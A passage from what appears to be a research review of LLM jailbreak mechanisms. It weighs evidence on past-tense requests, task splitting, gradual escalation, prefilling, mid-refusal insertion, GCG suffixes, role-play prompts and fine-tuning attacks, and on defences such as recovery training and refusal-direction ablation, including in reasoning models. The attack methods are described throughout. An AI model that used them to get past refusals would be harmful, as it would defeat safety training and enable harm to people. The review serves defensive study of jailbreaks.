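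Fine-tuning the model against past-tense requests, with the multipliers temporarily in place, also protected it against the other attacks. Success fell from 15% to 1% for GCG and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak. But the fine-tuned model also refused 66.8% of difficult harmless requests, up from 28.9% before. A model that refuses so much more often will resist many unrelated attacks, so these results don't by themselves show that the attacks exploit a shared weakness.

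Park and colleagues argue that the model recognises the harm in past-tense requests, but that the tense keeps this recognition from triggering a refusal. They didn't measure recognition directly but relied on other work showing that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Andriushchenko and Flammarion provide some support from OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before answering. Summaries of this reasoning often mentioned that a past-tense request might be harmful, then treated it as a question about history.

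"Misreading" may therefore be too strong a word for some of these cases. A model might fail to detect the harm, or detect it and wrongly classify the question as acceptable. Either error could come before the compliant opening and explain it.

### Harm spread over several answers

In splitting, the attacker divides a harmful task into questions that seem innocent and puts the answers together afterwards. Suppose that a task has five parts and that a model answers each question 95% of the time when someone asks it normally. If the chances are independent, the attacker will get all five answers about 77% of the time:

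0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The attacker hasn't raised the opening factor for any of these answers. Each one starts with compliance because the question deserves a helpful reply, so there is no refusal to overcome. The harm lies in the combination of answers, so there is no single opening to steer, and a judge that reads the answers separately may find nothing harmful in any of them.

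(Wei and colleagues tested an attack called payload splitting, which succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 59% to Claude v1.3. Despite the name, it breaks up sensitive words inside a single prompt, so it is closer to an encoded request.)

In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with something harmless and moves in small steps to a request that the model would refuse if it came first. By then, the conversation contains many of the model's own cooperative answers, which may work like the demonstrations in many-shot priming. The opening of the last answer could then matter a great deal, but the attacker doesn't need to specify it, and the earlier conversation might also affect the rest of the answer.

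In Marx and Dunaiski's study, conversations were much more effective than single translated requests.

| Language | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 83.6% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Afrikaans | 60.0% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 78.2% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Kiswahili | 41.8% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 70.9% (DeepSeek) |

The attack worked well in English, so unfamiliar language can't be the main cause. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, success was 7 points higher in Afrikaans than in English but 11 points lower in Kiswahili. These rates are for whole conversations, so they don't separate the effect of the earlier turns from the effect of having several chances to get a harmful answer.

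In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a jailbreak succeeds. They attacked 15 models with GCG and three other automated methods, then asked related follow-up questions with no further attack. The models gave harmful answers to an average of 52.9% to 64.7% of the follow-ups, depending on the first attack. Claude 3 Sonnet and the Llama 2 models were among the most resistant. With GCG as the first attack, the rate was 15.0% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 86.4% for Koala-7B.

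Many of the follow-ups asked for more detail about a step in the first answer, so they would have made no sense without it. A follow-up could look ordinary because the harmful subject came from the earlier conversation. This supports the idea that harm can depend on more than one request and answer. But the original attack also stayed in the conversation and could still have influenced the model.

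Yang and colleagues also followed the first request with unrelated harmful ones, whether or not the first attack had worked. Average success was between 20.4% and 28.7%. We can't attribute the gap between related and unrelated follow-ups to the conversation alone. Related follow-ups came only after successful attacks, which favours requests that the model was already likely to answer, and different judges scored the two kinds of follow-up. Some of these models also answer many harmful requests without any attack, so we would need to compare the unrelated follow-ups with the same requests asked on their own.

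Neither study tests a task split into innocent parts. The argument that splitting needs no steered opening is logically strong, but these experiments don't measure how often splitting works. Researchers could send each question in a fresh conversation and judge the collected answers together. If the answers were as useful to the attacker as those from a continuous conversation, the model's earlier compliance would have played no part. To test escalation, researchers could keep the final request and the opening of the answer the same and change only the earlier conversation.

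### Harm that follows a refusal

The opening of an answer can also be completely safe. Lyu and colleagues tested this case by cutting off a refusal to a harmful request at a random point, adding the first few words of a harmful answer, and having the model continue from there. Prefilling is the special case in which the cut comes before the first word of the refusal.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, more than 75% of these tests produced a continuation that Lyu and colleagues counted as harmful. Longer harmful passages generally worked better, but Lyu and colleagues report that even ten tokens could turn a refusal into compliance. The effect was just as large in a version of Llama-2 that they had given another round of ordinary refusal training.

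| Harmful tokens supplied | At the start of the answer | After part of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 75 | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| 100 | 84.3% | 85.8% |

The partial refusal made no visible difference, although it should have protected the model if the first words decided the outcome. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the basic weakness is the model's tendency to continue whatever it is currently writing. They also use this tendency to explain why refusal training changes so little after the opening. In their view, the start of an answer is only the easiest place to exploit it.

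They describe the danger at any point in an answer by a margin

Φ = log p(harmful continuation | text so far) − log p(refusal | text so far)

If the margin Φ is positive, the harmful continuation is more likely than the refusal. If Φ is 2, it is about 7.4 times as likely. A prefilled opening, a suffix or a harmful passage in the middle of an answer could each produce a positive margin, and the definition does not refer to the first few tokens.

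This seems to conflict with the earlier result that a few words of refusal prevent nearly all harmful answers, even from a base model. The two are compatible if we separate the chance that an answer turns from refusal to compliance from what happens after it turns. Assuming that there can be no harm without a turn,

P(harm | refusal opening) = P(turn | refusal opening) × P(harm | refusal opening, turn)

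Suppose an answer that starts with a refusal has a 1% chance of turning, and 80% of answers that turn become harmful. The overall chance of harm is then only 0.8%. Lyu and colleagues supplied the turn themselves, which raised the 1% to 100%. Their experiment shows that a refusal gives little protection after the turn, but not that models often turn by themselves.

The experimenter therefore needs control over the model's output, as in prefilling. An attacker who can only send the model messages would have to get it to make the turn, and the experiment doesn't show how easy that is.

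Another limitation is that Lyu and colleagues scored only the next 50 tokens, using the phrase rule. A model that had already said "I cannot" might go on to suggest a safe alternative, and this rule would count that as harmful. The researchers could have measured this error by inserting a harmless passage at the same points and counting how often the next 50 tokens contained no refusal phrase. The 75% figure may be well above the true rate of harmful continuations, though the rule would also miss any harm that came after those 50 tokens.

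Some prompts seem to make a model refuse and then comply, like the one whose required format led a model to decline and then write a long guide. Fine-tuning can also produce models that do this.

Wei and colleagues tested another possible example, an attack that adds many unrelated instructions to the harmful request. It succeeded on 44% of requests to GPT-4 and 47% of requests to Claude v1.3. If the model dealt with a harmless instruction first, the first words of its answer would have belonged to that task, and the decision about the harmful request would have come later. Wei and colleagues attribute the attack's success to mismatched generalisation and don't report where in the answers the harmful content began.

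These cases conflict with the claim that all jailbreaks work by producing an affirmative opening, as long as "opening" means the first five to twenty tokens. If a harmful answer starts with "I cannot", an affirmative opening can't have caused the harm.

### Is there always a compliant token somewhere?

A defender of the shared mechanism could reply that every harmful answer must contain a token, early or late, at which the model begins to comply, and that the rest follows once the model has written it. The insertion experiment might then support this view, because it shows the same kind of continuation in the middle of an answer.

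No result could count against this reply if we find the token by reading the finished answer, because every harmful answer has a first harmful word. Identifying that word also doesn't explain why the model wrote it. Finding the token this way repeats the mistake of choosing the length of the opening after seeing where compliance becomes clear.

The reply becomes a testable hypothesis if its defenders say in advance how to recognise the token and what it will do. Using Lyu and colleagues' margin, for example, they might predict that any two attacks that produce the same margin and the same most recent words will lead to equally harmful continuations, whatever else is in the prompt. The results for GCG already count against a strong version of this prediction, because many suffixes made answers more harmful even after the same prefilled opening, though that experiment did not match the margins.

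The first words fail to explain disguised requests for a different reason. Forcing the model to begin with "I cannot" would probably stop it from answering a harmful question disguised as one about the past, so in a sense the answer needs a compliant opening. But the same words would also stop the model from giving a soup recipe, so this need doesn't explain why the model treats the disguised question as one it should answer.

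When an attacker splits a harmful task into innocent parts, the model's answer to each part contains compliant tokens. An ordinary user who asked the same questions for a good reason would get those tokens in the same places. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the answers, so no token in any single answer distinguishes the attack from ordinary use.

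## Does training past the first tokens stop every kind of jailbreak?

The last of the four tests of the shared mechanism was to train a model to recover from a compliant start and see which attacks still work. Suppose that this training lowers the chance of a harmful answer to at most c, whatever the opening. The exclusivity claim then implies that

P(harm | x, a) = Σₒ P(o | x, a) · P(harm | x, o) ≤ c

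for every attack a, because an average can't be larger than its largest term. No suffix, set of demonstrations or character could do better than prefilling the most dangerous opening.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues trained a model with recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request, the first few tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal, which often interrupts the answer in mid-sentence. They minimised

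α · E[ −log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log p(y′ | x′) ]

where x is a harmful request, h is a harmful answer and r is a refusal. The second term uses ordinary requests x′ and the original model's own answers y′, to keep the model helpful. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model learns to stop after the harmful words without learning to write them. This gives it the practice at recovering that ordinary refusals lack.

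Meta has not published its full training process, so Qi and colleagues further trained the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests and set α to 0.2. The table shows the attack success rates. AdvBench is the set of requests used in the original GCG paper.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
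| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

All three attacks became less successful, as we would expect if they share a mechanism. The model lost little general ability. Its score on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with those of an older model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

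Qi and colleagues also varied the longest harmful start that they used in training.

| Longest harmful start in training | 5 tokens prefilled | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

A model trained to recover only from prefills of up to five tokens lost most of its protection when 40 tokens were prefilled. Training with prefills of up to 100 tokens still worked fairly well at 160. Recovery therefore extends somewhat past the range used in training, but an attacker who knew the range was short could prefill more tokens.

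### What is left of GCG

GCG still succeeded on 18.4% of HEx-PHI requests, about four times the rate for prefilling 40 tokens. Both tests used the same requests and judge. The prefilling test left the system prompt empty, which generally makes attacks easier, while the GCG test used Meta's safety instructions as the system prompt. If GCG worked only by producing openings like the prefilled ones, it should have succeeded less than 5% of the time.

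One explanation is that the suffix also makes the rest of the answer more harmful, as Ben-Tov and colleagues found on Gemma2-2B. The other is that GCG found openings that the training had missed. Qi and colleagues ran the search again on the trained model and reported the best three of ten runs, so the search had a good chance of finding any such openings, whereas the prefilling test used only one harmful answer per request. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by prefilling the trained model with the openings GCG produced on it, without the suffix. If the answers were still harmful, the training had missed those openings.

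The training removed 71% of GCG's success on AdvBench but only 50% on HEx-PHI, and the success rates that remained were almost equal. Perhaps a similar share of requests in each set is vulnerable to something other than the opening, but with only two sets this could easily be a coincidence.

Some of the model's improvement after training may have come from extra refusal training, because half of the examples with harmful requests were ordinary refusals. Ruling this out requires a control model trained only on ordinary refusals.

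### Harmful words in the middle of an answer

Lyu and colleagues include this control in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They trained three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same 256 harmful requests, one with ordinary refusals, one with recovery examples, and one with examples that have harmful words inserted partway through a refusal. They then tested each version with prefilling and with the insertion attack, which places harmful words after part of a refusal.

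| Training | Prefilling, 25 tokens | Prefilling, 100 tokens | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery examples | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Insertion examples | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable to prefilling, so the recovery examples must have made the difference. After recovery training, the success rate of the insertion attack with 25 harmful tokens also fell, from 76.6% to 18.4%, although none of the training examples had harmful words after a partial refusal. The model had learned something about recovering in general, so Lyu and colleagues seem too harsh when they say that the training transfers poorly to insertion. However, the model was still nearly five times as vulnerable to insertion as to prefilling.

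For each insertion example, Lyu and colleagues cut a refusal at 32 random points and added the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each. They then trained the model to refuse from the point where it was most likely to continue the harmful answer. They found this point with a version of their margin Φ that compares the average log-probability of the next harmful tokens with that of the most likely of four short refusals.

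Insertion training worked well against insertion attacks on Llama-2, but its advantage depended on where the harmful words appeared. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the success rate of 25-token insertion attacks to 0.3%, compared with 13.2% for recovery training. However, prefilling attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time after insertion training, compared with 7.1% after recovery training. The insertion points were spread over the whole refusal, so the model had little practice at recovering from the start.

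All of these percentages come from applying the phrase rule to the next 50 tokens. The training teaches a model to produce the kind of phrase that this rule detects. A model that wrote "I cannot fulfill" and then resumed the harmful answer would pass the test. This is a real concern because Lyu and colleagues had shown that a refusal gives little protection once harmful words follow it. A judge that read the whole answer would measure recovery better.

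They also tried four attacks on the original Llama-2 and one of the versions trained on insertions, using 200 HarmBench requests. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to write and revise prompts, and AutoDAN repeatedly changes prompts and selects among them.

| Attack | Original model | After insertion training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 34.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| TAP | 5.5% | 1.0% |
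| AutoDAN | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Only the GCG result is impressive, since AutoDAN had succeeded on just one request to begin with, PAIR on 15 and TAP on 11. More importantly, this comparison leaves out the versions trained on ordinary refusals and recovery examples, so we can't tell whether GCG failed because the model could recover at any point or because it had received more refusal training of some kind.

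### Recovery training on four models

A controlled study shows that recovery training doesn't weaken every attack. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four open-weight models on 2,000 harmful requests, together with harmless conversations. One version of each model learned from ordinary refusals, and another also learned from recovery examples with 20 to 25 harmful tokens. Refusals normally begin before that point, according to work they cite by Yuan and colleagues (2025) on a method called DeRTa, which found that the first refusal token usually appears within the first 20 tokens.

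Each cell in the next table gives the attack success rate after ordinary refusal training, followed by the rate after recovery training.

| Model | Prefilling | GCG | Handwritten prompts | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82.7% → 3.0% | 62% → 50% | 3.0% → 4.5% | 58.8% → 46.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 64.5% → 0.2% | 42% → 20% | 1.0% → 2.5% | 0.4% → 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% → 0.6% | 78% → 40% | 17.7% → 10.1% | 77.5% → 92.5% |
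| Gemma-7B | 10.0% → 0.2% | 40% → 2% | 3.5% → 2.5% | 73.9% → 73.9% |

Recovery training stopped nearly all prefilling attacks on every model. It also stopped most GCG attacks on Gemma, but half still worked on Llama-3. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, succeeded somewhat less often on Llama-3 and more often on Mistral. We would expect this if the disguise keeps the model from treating the request as one it should refuse, since a model can learn to recover from a harmful start and still not recognise that it has made one.

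The gap on Llama-3 between GCG (50%) and prefilling (3%) is much larger than the one Qi and colleagues found on Llama-2. Training used harmful openings of only 20 to 25 tokens, and GCG might produce shorter ones, which could explain part of the gap. But this is unlikely to explain all 47 points, because a harmful answer with a shorter opening would soon reach the trained range.

Ordinary refusal training, the control, raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 24% on the original model to 62%. It also raised prefilling's success rate on Llama-2 from 30.1% to 64.5%. The extra training may have damaged some protection that the developers had built in. Recovery training appears to double GCG's success rate compared with the original Llama-3, but slightly reduces it compared with the control. Studies without a control can therefore overstate or understate a defense's benefit.

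Training Llama-2 on ordinary refusals alone cut CodeAttack's success rate from 49.0% to 0.4%. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on a mixture of ordinary refusals and recovery examples, which cut the attack's success rate from 82.5% to 53.5%. Much of that improvement could therefore have come from the ordinary refusals.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Xie and colleagues designed a further kind of training, called DeepRefusal, to protect the internal state behind refusals as well as the words. It builds on the refusal direction, whose removal stops many models from refusing. During training, the software removes this direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens:

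h′ = h − Q · M · (h · r̂) r̂

The formula for removing a direction is the same as before, except that it now includes two switches, Q and M, each of which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Q controls whether the direction can be removed at a given layer, and M controls whether it is removed at a given token within that layer. When p is 0.5, the direction is removed at about a quarter of the combinations of layer and token. The model still has to produce the refusal, so it must learn to do so without much of its usual internal signal.

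The full method combines random removal with recovery examples. Xie and colleagues also tested each part separately on Llama-3, including against an attacker who removes the refusal direction while the model answers.

| Training | Prefilling | Direction removed | CodeAttack | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% | 58.8% | 62% |
| With recovery examples | 3.0% | 77.7% | 46.7% | 50% |
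| With random removal | 83.7% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 50% |
| With both | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |

This is probably the best evidence from any defence on whether jailbreaks share a mechanism. Training on recovery examples stopped prefilling but did little against the removal of the refusal direction, while training with random removal did the opposite. If both attacks exploited the same weakness, either kind of training should have helped against both. Random removal also provided most of the protection against CodeAttack, so teaching the model to recover from a harmful start was not the important part of the defence against that attack.

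GCG succeeded half the time after either kind of training alone, but almost never after both. We would expect this if GCG can work through the opening or through the internal state, and its search uses whichever is still vulnerable. It also fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a suffix affects more than the opening words.

A general increase in caution can't explain the pattern. On 200 harmless prompts designed to look suspicious, the version trained on ordinary refusals refused 39.5%, the version with recovery examples 20.0% and the version with both 28.5%. The version trained on ordinary refusals was thus the most cautious of the three, yet it was also the easiest to attack. More random removal does make a model more cautious, however, and with p at 1, refusals of harmless prompts rose to 49.5%.

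The full method worked less well on Mistral and Llama-2. On Mistral, CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time. On Llama-2, the original refusal direction no longer helped an attacker after training, but a direction recalculated on the trained model succeeded 36.9% of the time. The model may have moved part of its refusal signal to a new direction instead of spreading it widely. The method is also sensitive to details. When Xie and colleagues used a separate direction for each layer of Llama-3, GCG succeeded 68% of the time.

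After this training, Llama-3's scores for knowledge and mathematics fell only slightly, but its rating on MT-bench, a test of conversation, dropped from 6.89 to 5.94. Most of that drop came from the additional training itself, since training on ordinary refusals alone reduced the rating to 6.27.

Two other defences in the same study also worked much better against some attacks than others, which would be unexpected if the attacks shared one mechanism. Circuit breakers disrupt activations associated with harmful content, and latent adversarial training trains a model to refuse while its activations are disturbed. On Llama-3, both reduced the success rate of prefilling to below 1% and that of GCG to 2% or less, but CodeAttack still succeeded 45.7% of the time against circuit breakers and 49.2% against latent adversarial training.

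### Teaching recovery inside the prompt

Examples in the prompt can also teach a model to recover, without changing its parameters. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) placed demonstrations before the harmful request. Some showed an assistant refusing immediately, and others showed it starting to comply, then writing "However" and declining. In the most effective version, the assistant switched to refusing at different points in different demonstrations.

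The table shows how often prefilling six tokens succeeded on AdvBench, as scored by a judge model.

| Model | No demonstrations | Immediate refusals | Refusals after a compliant start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 86.7% | 28.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 22.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 63.1% |

Demonstrations of immediate refusal show a model how to begin an answer, which doesn't help if an attacker has already written the beginning. Demonstrations of an answer that starts to comply and then refuses worked much better on every model. Nobody had retrained these models, so they must already have been able to stop after a compliant start. This agrees with Bach and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1 retains a weak tendency to refuse after its first few tokens.

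The defence was less reliable under other conditions. On Mistral, attacks succeeded 24.8% of the time with four prefilled tokens and 63.1% with six. On SorryBench, a broader set of 450 requests on 45 topics, the demonstrations reduced the success rate only from 68.2% to 62.9% on Vicuna-7B and from 42.0% to 37.3% on Llama-3.1. Xue and colleagues note that the defence often depends on how closely the demonstrations resemble the request. The models may have learned to refuse particular kinds of question more than to reconsider any harmful answer.

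They also found that most models refused many more harmless questions when given these demonstrations, and larger models did no better. They attribute this to a shortage of sentences in the original training text that reverse direction in this way. A simpler explanation is that every demonstration paired a harmful question with an eventual refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse everything. Adding harmless questions with normal answers might reduce the problem, much as ordinary requests did in Qi and colleagues' training.

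### Role-play after a fixed opening

Xue and colleagues also combined prefilling with three jailbreaks from Wei and colleagues: AIM, Evil Confidant and a ban on refusal phrases. This lets us compare role-play prompts with the opening held fixed, although they didn't design the experiment for that purpose. The next table gives the attack success rates on 100 requests, as scored by the judge model, when the prompt included demonstrations of refusing after a compliant start.

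| Model | Prefilling only | With AIM | With Evil Confidant | With the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 3% | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 30% | 59% | 53% |
| Vicuna-7B | 10% | 72% | 75% | 78% |

Both role-play prompts made the continuation more harmful on all three models, though the size of the effect varied widely. The exclusivity claim is therefore false for these prompts, at least when the defence is in place. On Vicuna, the ban on refusal phrases was as effective as the role-play prompts, but the banned phrases include the word "however", on which this defence relies.

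The role-play prompts seem to raise the continuation factor in two ways. On Vicuna, they stopped the model from going back to a refusal. Prefilling alone got past the phrase rule 12% of the time, compared with 56% with AIM and 68% with Evil Confidant. On Llama-3.1, with immediate refusals as demonstrations, prefilling alone already got past the phrase rule 76% of the time, but the judge found no harmful answers. The model often just completed a sentence restating the request. Adding AIM raised the success rate measured by the judge to 79%, mostly by getting the model to write something of substance.

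The success rate measured by the judge also rose on Llama-3.1 without demonstrations, from 10% to 70% with AIM and 80% with Evil Confidant. Every figure for this condition is a multiple of ten, so the sample may have been very small. Xue and colleagues also limited answers to 65 new tokens, which would hide any later refusal. Both prompts contain rules and required labels as well as a character, so the experiment doesn't isolate the character's effect.

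### Gaps in the tests

None of the four studies includes many-shot priming in its main tests. Anil and colleagues found that more refusal training raised the number of demonstrations an attacker needed without changing how quickly the model learned from them. Recovery training might do the same, or it might make the demonstrations useless by making compliant openings safe. The demonstrations could also teach the model not to recover, since each one shows an assistant complying to the end. Running the attack with increasing numbers of demonstrations on models trained with ordinary refusals and on models trained with recovery examples would show which is right.

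Most of the training results for role-play come from mixed collections of handwritten prompts. Qi and colleagues used prompts that internet users had shared. The prompts' success rate fell from 4.0% to zero, but it started too low for training to make much difference. In the study by Xie and colleagues, handwritten prompts originally succeeded 82.8% of the time on Mistral. Training on ordinary refusals cut this to 17.7%, and recovery examples reduced it only to 10.1%, so learning to recover was not the main reason for the drop. Neither study reports results for role-play separately.

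The evidence on encoded requests comes mainly from CodeAttack. Qi and colleagues also tried the Self-Cipher attack, but it never succeeded on Llama-2, even before the training. The Base64 attack would be a useful test to add if the model could read the encoding.

Some tests did allow the attacker to adapt. GCG searched for new suffixes on Qi and colleagues' model, and PAIR and TAP revise their prompts in response to a model's answers. But GCG still aimed at an affirmative opening, which is a poor target once a model has learned to recover from such openings. Geisler and colleagues' whole-answer scoring would be a harder test of models with recovery training, and an attacker using it may well succeed more often than GCG, which had an 18.4% success rate on HEx-PHI.

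An attacker who can fine-tune the model has an easier way to jailbreak it. Qi and colleagues applied their fine-tuning attacks to Llama-2 with and without recovery training.

| Fine-tuning data | Without recovery training | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient persona | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Hidden trigger, with the trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% |
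| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |

Recovery training prevented most of the accidental damage from harmless data, but each of the three deliberate attacks still produced harmful answers more than half the time. An attacker who trains the model on complete harmful answers changes the later tokens as well as the opening, so the attack can undo both the refusal and the recovery behaviour.

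## Do the first tokens still decide the outcome in reasoning models and current services?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small, older models that start answering as soon as they have processed the prompt. Many systems in use in late 2026 write out long reasoning before answering, and the companies that host them often add separate software that can decline a request or cut off an answer.

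### Which opening should the claim be about?

A reasoning model writes its working, then a marker that ends the working, then the answer. Its first tokens therefore belong to the working, and "Sure, here is" or "I cannot" may come hundreds of tokens later. If r is the reasoning and o is the opening of the visible answer, the decomposition becomes

P(harm | x, a) = Σᵣ Σₒ P(r | x, a) · P(o | x, a, r) · P(harm | x, a, r, o)

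An attack can now change the opening of the visible answer by changing the reasoning, r, that leads to it. An opening still has to be short, so r as a whole can't count as an opening.

The claims "the first tokens decide the outcome" and "jailbreaks work by producing an affirmative opening" are about the same few words in a chatbot that doesn't reason, but about different words in a reasoning model. I think the first claim should then be about the opening five to twenty tokens of the reasoning, because everything the model writes afterward depends on them. The second should be about the visible answer, where the model would normally announce that it will comply.

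### Where open reasoning models refuse

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open-weight models. Three had learned to reason by imitating a larger model (distillation). OpenAI had trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, to reason about its safety policies. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, they generated five reasoning traces and then five answers from each trace. They scored only the visible answers, using the StrongREJECT judge.

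If all the answers that follow one stretch of reasoning score 0 and all those that follow another score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 over all the answers but zero among answers that share the same reasoning. On many requests, fixing the reasoning reduced the spread sharply, in some cases from about 0.5 to nearly zero. A small reduction is not evidence that the reasoning matters, because sorting 25 scores into random groups of five would also lower the average spread by about a tenth. The larger drops show that the reasoning often determines the outcome before the visible answer begins.

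In those cases the visible opening looks more like a result of the decision than its cause. But Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't force a contrary opening after the reasoning, so a few prefilled words might still have overturned the decision.

They then looked for the point where the outcome was settled, using 32 requests per model whose outcome varied with the reasoning. They kept the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and regenerated the rest ten times from each point. The first sentence often determined the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while the outcome was settled more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

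For one request about identity theft, they prefilled the distilled model's reasoning with five different first sentences, 15 times each. A sentence that treated the request as the model's own problem led to an average harm score of 0.98, compared with 0.00 for one that described someone asking the question. Both began with the same two words, and neither promised to help. Another sentence of the first kind led to a score of only 0.18, so the pattern isn't entirely reliable. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a second model distilled from the same teacher.

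On requests chosen because this model might either comply or refuse, about twenty tokens can decide which it does, without any affirmative opening. The difference from GPT-OSS-20B may come from how OpenAI trained that model or from its larger size.

Another study instead places the failure at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse, and applied it at every token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate rose and levelled off at about the same height as in related well-aligned models, then fell abruptly over the last few tokens of the reasoning, just before the visible answer. Well-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

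The classifier behind this result learned from refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary ones, so it may partly track the subject of the conversation. Also, a low estimate just before the visible answer may show only that a compliant word is coming, as with the template tokens of older models.

The intervention by Yin and colleagues is more convincing. When they suppressed what they counted as about 3% of the attention heads, attack success on poorly aligned models fell below 10%. These heads evidently help turn a likely refusal into compliance. The experiment did not hold the opening of the visible answer fixed, so it doesn't show whether the heads affect anything beyond that opening.

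Both studies included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and their seemingly conflicting accounts may both be right. The first sentence could make the outcome predictable, while the activations that produce it change only at the end. The studies also used different requests, because Yamaguchi and colleagues excluded those the model always refused or always answered.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from their four models. Harmful answers increased, but less reliably than in models that don't reason, and scores on ordinary reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. A single direction therefore seems to isolate refusal less well in these models.

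### The same words in the prompt and in the answer

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, published in January 2026, provides the broadest comparison of positions. It covers 32 open-weight models from 13 families, released between September 2023 and December 2025, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. For each harmful request, another model wrote a short passage that treated the request as a task to plan. The researchers put this passage either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the tested model's output. A stronger version added a sentence of approval and a sentence announcing good steps to follow.

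Only the order of the passage and the chat template tokens differed. At the end of the prompt, the passage raised the average attack success rate by 2.8 percentage points when models reasoned first and 5.0 points when they answered directly. At the start of the output, it raised the rate by 34.6 and 41.4 points. The success rate rose the most for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, from 0.6% to 96.5%.

These rates count an output as unsafe if either the reasoning or the visible answer is unsafe. The study reports separate rates for the reasoning and the answer for nine reasoning models on one benchmark, using the stronger passage.

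| Position of the passage | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe visible answer | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 6.7% | 8.5% | 11.8% |
| Start of the reasoning | 26.0% | 16.6% | 32.5% |

Moving the passage added 21 points to the combined rate but only 8 points to the rate for visible answers. Judging from the figures, about 10% of outputs were unsafe in both parts, so roughly three in five outputs with unsafe reasoning still ended in a safe answer. A compliant start to the reasoning makes a harmful answer more likely but often doesn't produce one. The judge model may also have overcounted unsafe reasoning, because it sometimes flagged reasoning that only discussed a harmful request before refusing it.

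The study explains the effect of position in two ways. Safety training teaches models to assess harmful text in the user's message, but rarely includes harmful text after the marker that opens the model's turn. And attention tends to favour recent tokens. The argument writes the output of attention as a weighted sum

α_U V_U + α_A V_A + α_S V_S

where U is the request, A is the inserted passage, S is the template tokens, each V is the information that part supplies and each α is its share of attention. If the last part receives nearly all the attention, the output resembles V_S when the passage is in the prompt and V_A when it starts the answer. Since the passage is more harmful than the template tokens, the second position gives a more harmful output.

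The paper calls this a simplified proof, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. A model that attended only to its last few tokens couldn't answer the user's question. The template tokens also carry information gathered from the prompt, as the experiments on GCG suffixes showed. The first explanation is more plausible, and fits the finding that recovery examples, which do put harmful text after the marker, greatly reduce the effect of prefilling.

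### Forcing the reasoning and forcing the answer

In GPT-OSS-120B, the position of prefilled text within the output can matter a great deal. When Struppek and colleagues put the text at the start of the model's reasoning, all 23 kinds together succeeded on only 25% of requests. Success rose to at least 99% when they put it in the visible answer, so that the model did no reasoning first. In the January 2026 study, none of the model's outputs on AdvBench were unsafe when the stronger passage was in its reasoning, but 35.2% were unsafe when the passage was in its answer.

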